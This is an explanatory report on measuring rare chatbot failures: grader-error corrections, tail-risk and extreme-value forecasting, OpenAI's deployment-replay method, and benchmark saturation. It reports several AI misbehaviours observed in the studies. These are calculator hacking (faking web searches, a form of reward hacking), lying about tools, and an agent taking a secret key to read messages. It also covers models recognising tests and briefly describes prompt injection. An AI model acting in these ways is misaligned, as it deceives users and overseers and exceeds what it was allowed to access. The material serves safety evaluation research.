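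Reports can also leave it unclear whether a trial is a prompt or a response. For Claude 2 in 2023, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Kaur calculates from the published numbers that the share of prompts that can draw such a response is between 0.33% and 3.09%. The share of responses that were harmful is closer to what users experience, but it cannot be calculated from those numbers.

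A test that finds no failures also doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate for prompts unlike those in the test. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 opening messages from real users and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The real messages came mostly from ordinary use. The benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

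### How common distress is among ChatGPT's users

A developer has to know how common a kind of message is to convert the failure rate on those messages into a number of failures. OpenAI published estimates of how common messages were for three kinds of distress in October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
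| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For every 100 million weekly users, these rates amount to about 70,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 150,000 in each of the other groups, with some people in more than one. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

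These figures describe what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied or what happened to anyone. If, hypothetically, ChatGPT replied badly to 5% of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania, there would be five bad replies per million messages overall. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect on such low rates.

### Why most alarms are false

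Nobody can read billions of messages, so a developer has to estimate prevalence with software that flags likely cases. Suppose 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector catches 90% of them, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages, which is its false-positive rate. In a million messages, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
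| Real signs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No signs | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged messages are real cases, so the detector's precision is about 8%. It wrongly flags only one harmless message in 1,000, but harmless messages outnumber real cases by almost 10,000 to one. Treating the flagged share, 0.109%, as the prevalence would overestimate it about elevenfold. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise the precision to 47%.

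OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates alongside the prevalence estimates, so outsiders cannot check how much of the 0.01% is false alarms.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Let θ be the true rate, S the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate. The flagged share p consists of real cases that the detector catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

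p = Sθ + F(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the authors of a 1978 paper:

θ = (p − F)/(S − F)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying this correction to a grading model's scores and estimating both error rates from replies that people have labelled. The correction works well for common failures. If a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate fails 22% of replies, the true failure rate is (22 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 20%. If the developer had wrongly estimated the false-positive rate at 6%, the result would have been 19%.

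When failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors. The table shows the correction for the detector above, which flagged 0.109% of messages when the true rate was 0.01%.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.021% |
| 0.10% (correct) | 0.010% |
| 0.11% | −0.001% |

A mistake of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. To measure the rate that precisely at 95% confidence, people would have to check about 380,000 harmless messages.

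*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. The model's false-positive rate was 3.2%, and the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero when the model marked a smaller share of pairs as similar. This avoids a negative estimate, but a zero obtained this way does not mean that there were no similar pairs. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the automated check flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. The correction could not recover any of them, because the formula cannot give a positive rate when p = 0.

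*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers a method called PPI++. It takes the failure rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's results on the full data and on that sample. This does not rely on separate estimates of the grader's two error rates. But if the true rate is 0.01%, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing no failures, so estimating rare failures still requires a lot of labelling.

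Having people check the flagged messages is cheaper. If they read 1,000 and confirm 83, about 8% of flagged messages are real cases. Since 0.109% of all messages are flagged, the real cases that the detector caught make up about 0.009% of all messages. This calculation doesn't require a false-positive rate. It leaves out the cases that the detector missed, which are very hard to find because there are only ten among almost a million unflagged messages. A developer can look for them in other ways, such as through users' complaints, and treat 0.009% as a minimum until then.

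### Weighting by prevalence and severity

Fixed benchmarks usually give each subject a share of the score that has nothing to do with how often users raise it. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate on each subject by its prevalence in real conversations:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from the AIR-Bench 2024 safety benchmark and prevalences from the WildChat dataset. Two rows of the summary table in their paper contain an error. It gives violence a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079, which multiply out to 0.0015, but the printed result is 0.0115. For sexual content, 0.848 and 0.0593 give 0.0090, but the printed result is 0.0012. The fuller table in the paper's appendix shows what happened: the refusal rates and results for the two subjects have changed places. These are the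 corrected figures:

| Subject | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 |

The correction changes which subject ranks first, but the argument still holds. The refusal rates for sexual content and violence differ by only four percentage points, yet the model would comply with requests for sexual content almost ten times as often as with requests for violence, mainly because users ask for sexual content more often.

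The result is a rough estimate of exposure, because WildChat's users are not typical and benchmark prompts may be harder or more blatant than real messages on the same subject. The formula also counts every refusal as safe and every other reply as a failure. This suits a request for a weapon better than a message about self-harm, where a refusal may be the worse reply. Replaying ordinary conversations removes the need to multiply, because each subject already comes up as often as it does in use.

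Ranking failures by frequency alone can also put the wrong one first. Suppose that in a million conversations a model insults 500 users and tells two others to stop taking a medicine they need to stay alive. If each insult counts for 1 point and each instance of the medical advice for 1,000, the insults total 500 points and the advice totals 2,000. The advice would rank first at any weight above 250, so a team that cannot agree on its exact weight may still agree on the ranking.

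Yu and colleagues use the same approach in their small test about teenagers' mental health, with severity weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave replies below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers assigned it 59% of teenagers' use, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 5. A burden estimate can show where an improvement would help the most people, but a parent choosing between two chatbots would learn more from the failure rates.

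Every extra factor adds uncertainty. In another example, Yu and colleagues estimate an expected legal cost of around $10,000 a year for a service with 1,000 daily users. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate on attempts to extract copyrighted text by the share of requests that are such attempts, the chance of a lawsuit and the typical damages. They had no figure for how many attacks concern copyright, so they used the share of requests that are attacks of any kind, and they present the result as an illustration.

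### Estimating the risk from a single prompt

Weighting cannot help when a test has found no failures, because any weight times zero is zero. Running each prompt many times can provide more information. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply once may get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. In 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. Repetition also changed which models looked safer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate as Llama-3.1-8B when giving only its most likely reply, but reached only 63.9% with repeated attempts.

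Sampling 10,000 replies per prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given harmful reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. Fifty such replies in 500 samples would give an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, this matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have, and the grader's mistakes still affect the estimate.

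Liu and colleagues use only the original model. They pause its replies at intervals, make extra copies of the partial replies that seem likely to end in failure, and drop some of the others. They give each copy a share of the original reply's probability, so the final estimate is correct on average. They choose which replies to copy using signals from inside the model, so this method also suits developers better than outsiders.

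Estimates for still rarer events are less reliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often found no cases and returned an estimate of zero, while another tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily the comparison penalised underestimates. For a catastrophic harm, a developer might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

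All of these estimates are for chosen prompts or artificial sets of inputs, and they depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model, and the rewording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting from a small sample of prompts

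Because prompts differ so much, the main danger after release may come from a few that nobody tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-step method for forecasting how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set than the one tested.

1. For each test prompt, estimate p, the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. This is informative even if the behaviour never appears in the test.
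2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of making the model misbehave, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The forecast for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 is then 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and for the riskiest in 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60. We could make this forecast from a test of 1,000 prompts even if the model never misbehaved during the test.

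Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But across all the sample sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

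Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. The experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real users may change what they ask as they learn what a model can do.

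Two later studies tested the approach on other prompts. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the risk from the remaining 70% and got reliable results. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which makes the forecast easier.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test using real messages marked as toxic in WildChat. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. With 44 test prompts, at the deployment size where each model did worst, the true risk was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

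The sample of 44 prompts explains part of this, since Jones and colleagues used at least 100. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts to forecast a similar measure for one small model, and their forecasts were slightly too high on average. They also explain that forecasts from much larger samples can fail because the line describes only the kinds of prompt in the test, and a rare kind may be far more dangerous. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 usually contained none, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so its risk was far higher than the line predicted.

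Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast. In that experiment, retraining reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures much less likely. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the training needs examples of the rare prompts. A developer who sees only common prompts cannot forecast how the model will respond to a rare kind if its behaviour on the two is unrelated.

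## Replaying ordinary conversations before release

Deployment Simulation is OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations with a new model. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues compared its forecasts with the failure rates OpenAI measured after release, and with forecasts from one of the company's challenge sets.

### The five steps

1. Sample. The developer picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
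2. Regenerate. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the finished product.
3. Search. An automated audit reads the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts the replies that fail. The share of failures is the forecast.
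5. Check. After release, the developer runs the same graders on production traffic. It checks whether the audit missed anything important, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast was.

The fifth step lets a developer discover that its test was wrong, which few safety tests do. But the forecast and the check use the same graders, so both miss any problems those graders fail to recognize.

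### How often, and how badly

A challenge set over-represents difficult conversations, so it can give a very different impression of a model than a replay of ordinary conversations does. The table compares GPT-5.4's failures on Production Benchmarks, the OpenAI challenge set described earlier, with its failures in production traffic.

| Kind of failure | Share of challenge-set replies | Per 100,000 replies in production |
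|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |

GPT-5.4 failed more often on graphic violence than on sexual content in the challenge set, but disallowed sexual content was eight times as common in production. On non-violent crime, it had a perfect score in the challenge set and still gave about 11 bad replies in every 100,000.

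A challenge set remains the better way to study how a model behaves in the worst conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 resembles the sleepless driver's, a replay of 200,000 will contain about two of them, which is far too few to tell whether a new model handles such people well.

### How OpenAI tested the method

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, programming tools, employees' conversations and anything with a file attached, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

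The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved unsafe content, such as encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. The other nine were mostly dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the results of a web search. A GPT-5 model graded the last reply in each conversation.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest part of the study because the researchers froze them before seeing the results, whereas the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replays more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team inspected the production results.

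### Forecasting whether a failure becomes more common

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues could compare the replay's predictions with the challenge set's for nine kinds of unsafe content across three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Cases | Replay right | Challenge set right |
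|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by 1.5 times or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 64% to 99.8% | 25% to 81% |
| Rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Because both methods faced the same 13 cases, comparing them case by case is fairer. In five cases the replay was right and the challenge set was wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. That figure assumes the cases are independent, but they include the same kinds of failure in successive models. Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The replay got all four right, and the challenge set got two right.

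Saturation explains half of the challenge set's six misses. GPT-5 and its three successors had perfect scores on extremism, so the challenge set predicted no change each time. In production, the extremism rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. Without the extremism cases, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and the challenge set in seven. The replay's lead therefore came largely from a category in which the challenge set was no longer informative.

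The extremism category became informative again with the next model. OpenAI reported a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.5, after three earlier models had scored 100%. A challenge score can also fall because of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. Staff traced GPT-5.5's apparent decline on hate to requests to translate hateful text, which is permitted.

### Forecasting the rate

Forecasting how common a failure will be is harder than forecasting whether it will increase. A replay gives a rate directly, but a challenge score has to be converted into one. To do this, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each kind of failure, relating three earlier models' challenge scores to their production rates, and used it to estimate the rate for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so the challenge set was a weak baseline for this comparison.

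The replay gave the better estimate in six of nine categories. The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures that graders later counted, then averaged the difference between the two methods across categories. To test whether the average could be due to chance, they recalculated it with every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the nine differences. Of the 512 combinations, 24 favoured the replay at least as strongly as the real results did, which gives p = 0.047.

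The team does not treat this as confirmation. After seeing the production results, it found and corrected a mistake in the challenge set's estimates. Before the correction, the replay's forecasts had been more accurate in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). Non-violent crime, sexual content and extremism account for nearly all of the replay's net advantage. For non-violent crime, a perfect score on the challenge set led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The replay's forecast was 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

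The replay did not beat the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The replay's forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows failure rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 categories. The GPT-5.2 column is also the no-change forecast.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
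|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though that rate more than tripled. The no-change forecast was slightly closer than the replay for each of emotional dependence, self-harm and delusions, three of the failures most closely connected with harm to users. The replay did not predict the rise in encouragement of emotional dependence, which became two and a half times as common. Eight of its 11 forecasts for unsafe content were also too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error for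 someone deciding on a release.

Williams and colleagues attribute the overall result partly to the many rates that changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The replay was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A developer can separate the categories this way only after release. Doing so also favours the replay, because a no-change forecast is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group.

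OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across the three releases. The median error was 1.5 times, meaning that a forecast of 15 for a true rate of 10 would be typical. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, both with a median error of about 1.5 times.

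Replays are therefore most useful for detecting large changes. If a replay suggests that the rate of a failure will triple, a developer has good reason to investigate before release. A forecast of little change is weaker evidence, as the figures for emotional dependence show.

### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

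Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that replays can reveal new problems. GPT-5.1 was the first model to behave this way, so a test built from earlier models' failures would not have included it. Williams and colleagues audited a replay of GPT-5.1 after the fact and concluded that the audit would have exposed the behaviour before release. But they already knew about the behaviour, which was fairly common, and they accept that one such case is weak evidence of how reliably an audit would find something subtler. They could test only this case because they knew of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

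For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team acknowledges that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

### Where the errors come from

A replay can mispredict a model's failure rate in production because its conditions differ from those of the finished product, or because what users write changes. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra replay, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own users' conversations. If the replay had reproduced production conditions perfectly, its failure rate would have matched GPT-5.4's production rate, apart from chance. The difference in failure rate between this replay and the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, shows the effect of changes in what users wrote.

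Unrealistic conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Under perfectly realistic conditions, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, and they have since corrected this. The result is encouraging because engineers can improve the software more easily than they can predict what people will type.

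Failure rates also drift while a model is in use. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt rather than from users. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones would probably give better forecasts.

By July 2026 OpenAI was using a revised version of the replay method in its release process. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), staff replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. Comparing two replays removes distortions that affect both equally. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. No other change was statistically significant. The threshold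 for significance was lenient, since testing ten categories at the 10% level would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially alter the model's risk.

When GPT-5.5 continued its own users' conversations, the median error was a factor of only 1.2. This confirms that the conditions had become more realistic, but it does not test a forecast for a new model. OpenAI had published such forecasts for GPT-5.5 but could not check them fairly because it had since changed its method too much. A company that keeps improving its tools can easily lose the chance to carry out the fifth step.

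### Replaying work that uses tools

Sessions in which a model writes and runs software are harder to replay than chatbot conversations. A single task can involve hundreds of actions, such as editing files or contacting other computers, and the result of each action depends on the state of those files and computers at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

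Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 programming tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its models. The imitation improved as they gave the simulating model the original task record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to live services. A judging model then saw a real and a simulated version of each task and had to identify the real one. At first, it mistook the simulation for the real version 11.6% of the time. With all the improvements, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

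OpenAI used the technique before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 54,218 internal programming tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious cases were those a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about risks inside the company, because its employees use the model differently from the public.

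### How rare is too rare

OpenAI gives two different limits for what this method can detect. In its announcement, it says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues use a threshold of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000.

The figures can both be right because they concern different tasks. The lower limit applies to measuring how often a behaviour occurs. OpenAI does not explain how it chose this limit, but a behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in about 200,000 conversations, the number it took from each of the three earlier releases. There would still be a 37% chance of seeing no cases in such a sample.

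The threshold of one in 35,000 applies to discovering a new kind of misalignment in about 700,000 production conversations with GPT-5.4. The team assumed that its audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the chance of missing any of them was at most 5%. The audit found none, but the 5% figure holds only if ten appearances are enough for the audit to notice a behaviour reliably.

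Both limits still allow many failures. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate of one in 200,000 amounts to 12,500 messages daily. A larger replay would lower the limit, but a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a replay of a million. The researchers suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, much like the rare-event methods described earlier.

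### What a single reply leaves out

In a replay, the new model writes one reply at the end of a conversation that the old model helped shape, and nobody responds to that reply. If the new model is more flattering, its users might confide in it more, come back more often and gradually stop talking to friends, but a replay ends before any of this can happen.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. That result applies to failures that a grader can identify in one reply. The study did not measure harm that builds over weeks, so longer replays might still help predict it. The forecast for encouraging emotional dependence was about three times too low, but the study does not establish whether using single replies contributed to that error.

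OpenAI also ran long tests with simulated users on GPT-6 Astra. Such tests cover part of this gap, but their conversations are deliberately difficult, so they do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Researchers have to follow real users over time to find out how months of use affect them.

The sample may also leave out some of the people at greatest risk. Someone who is ashamed of a problem might use a temporary chat or refuse to let OpenAI use their data, and the study excluded both kinds of conversation. Its failure rates could therefore be too low for the most private topics, though nobody outside the company can check.

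### Whether models recognise the test

Replays look more like ordinary use than most tests do, so a model has less reason to behave unusually well. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

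| Measure | Production traffic | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

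The comparison is less relevant to challenge sets. The conventional tests were mathematics and programming benchmarks and artificial scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or deceive, not difficult conversations from real users. OpenAI notes that many of its own tests come from production traffic and don't have this problem. The study gives a good reason to prefer replays to artificial scenarios, but no reason to think models recognise a well-made challenge set as a test.

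Models can also sometimes tell that a replay is a test. In the 54,218 programming tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, compared with 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because the original traffic came from several models, OpenAI puts more weight on how well a judging model could tell replays from original tasks. The judge mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time. When staff excluded every task in which either model seemed aware of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. Awareness that the models expressed therefore does not explain Astra's better result, though unexpressed awareness could still matter, particularly because OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning.

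### Replays by outside researchers

Independent evaluators cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

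Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's full reasoning, which can reveal that it knew a statement was false. Without the reasoning, the average error for the dishonest and evasive behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that hiding the reasoning did the most damage to forecasts of whether a model conceals its uncertainty, for which the error roughly tripled.

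WildChat works best for ordinary conversation. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report unadjusted errors about 37 times as large as for the others. Very small counts may have inflated that figure, but the difference was also significant on a measure that allows for them. However, public conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

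A public dataset also lets evaluators compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models covered by both methods, the ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models in simulated conversations (a correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because Petri is designed to find serious misconduct, such as deception, while WildChat mostly contains everyday requests. Both rankings may reflect general quality. The judge might also have favoured OpenAI's models, and the researchers could check the forecasts against production data only for those models. WildChat can therefore help evaluators look for large differences between chatbots, but it is poorly suited to estimating how often a particular product fails.

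### Harms that have not happened yet

Challenge sets built from observed failures contain only problems that someone has already noticed. If people are slowly losing a skill because they rely on a chatbot, and nobody has recognised this, the set will contain no examples of it. Replays can reveal somewhat more, because a new model can fail in a new way on an old message, as GPT-5.1 did. But the messages were written to an older model. When a new model can do something its predecessor could not, such as break into well-protected computer systems without help, users will ask for things that do not appear in earlier conversations.

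Developers have to test for the worst dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, before anyone has observed a failure, so experts must imagine these dangers and write the tests themselves. OpenAI likewise describes replays as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests of rare, severe risks. The table lists the uses of the four methods.

| Method | Good for | Where it misleads | Who can run it |
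|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Testing for dangers that experts foresee, including harms that have not happened; catching sudden declines | Leading models may all score near the ceiling; prompts may not resemble real use; models may recognise the test | Anyone, if the items are public |
| Challenge set | Comparing models on known weaknesses and in the hardest conversations | Failure rates are far above those in ordinary use; new kinds of failure are missing | Developers, and outsiders who have collected failures |
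| Replay | Forecasting large changes in fairly common failures; finding new failures in ordinary use | Rare failures, gradual harm and new uses are missing; unrealistic tools can distort the rates | Developers, and outsiders with public conversations, though less accurately |
| Measurement after release | Finding actual failure rates and, if researchers follow users, effects on people | The first failures have already happened; graders may overlook some kinds | Developers for private traffic; outsiders through surveys, clinics and trials |

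## Keeping the tests informative and reporting them

A challenge set starts to become outdated as soon as developers act on it. They train the next model on similar conversations, its score rises, and the set increasingly reflects the faults of an older model that few people still use.

### How challenge sets wear out

OpenAI's tests for prompt injection went through this cycle in less than a year. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as an email, to make it disobey its user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in one test GPT-5.1 resisted 78.1% of the attacks, GPT-5.2 97.9% and GPT-5.4 99.8%. OpenAI had taken the test items from the same data it used for training, and warned that the scores did not show how a model would handle new attacks. In September 2026 OpenAI retired the test because it was saturated.

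The replacement tests, which OpenAI introduced in July, use an automated attacker. They approached saturation faster than the earlier tests. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79% on attacks hidden in outside material and 99.99% on attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI already considers the user-override part saturated.

Newer models also scored near 100% from the start on OpenAI's simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. GPT-5.4 scored between 97.7% and 98.5% on the three subjects. GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, two of OpenAI's faster models, both scored 100% on mental health, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). By October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) had a section on another test, MentalHealthBench, alongside the simulations.

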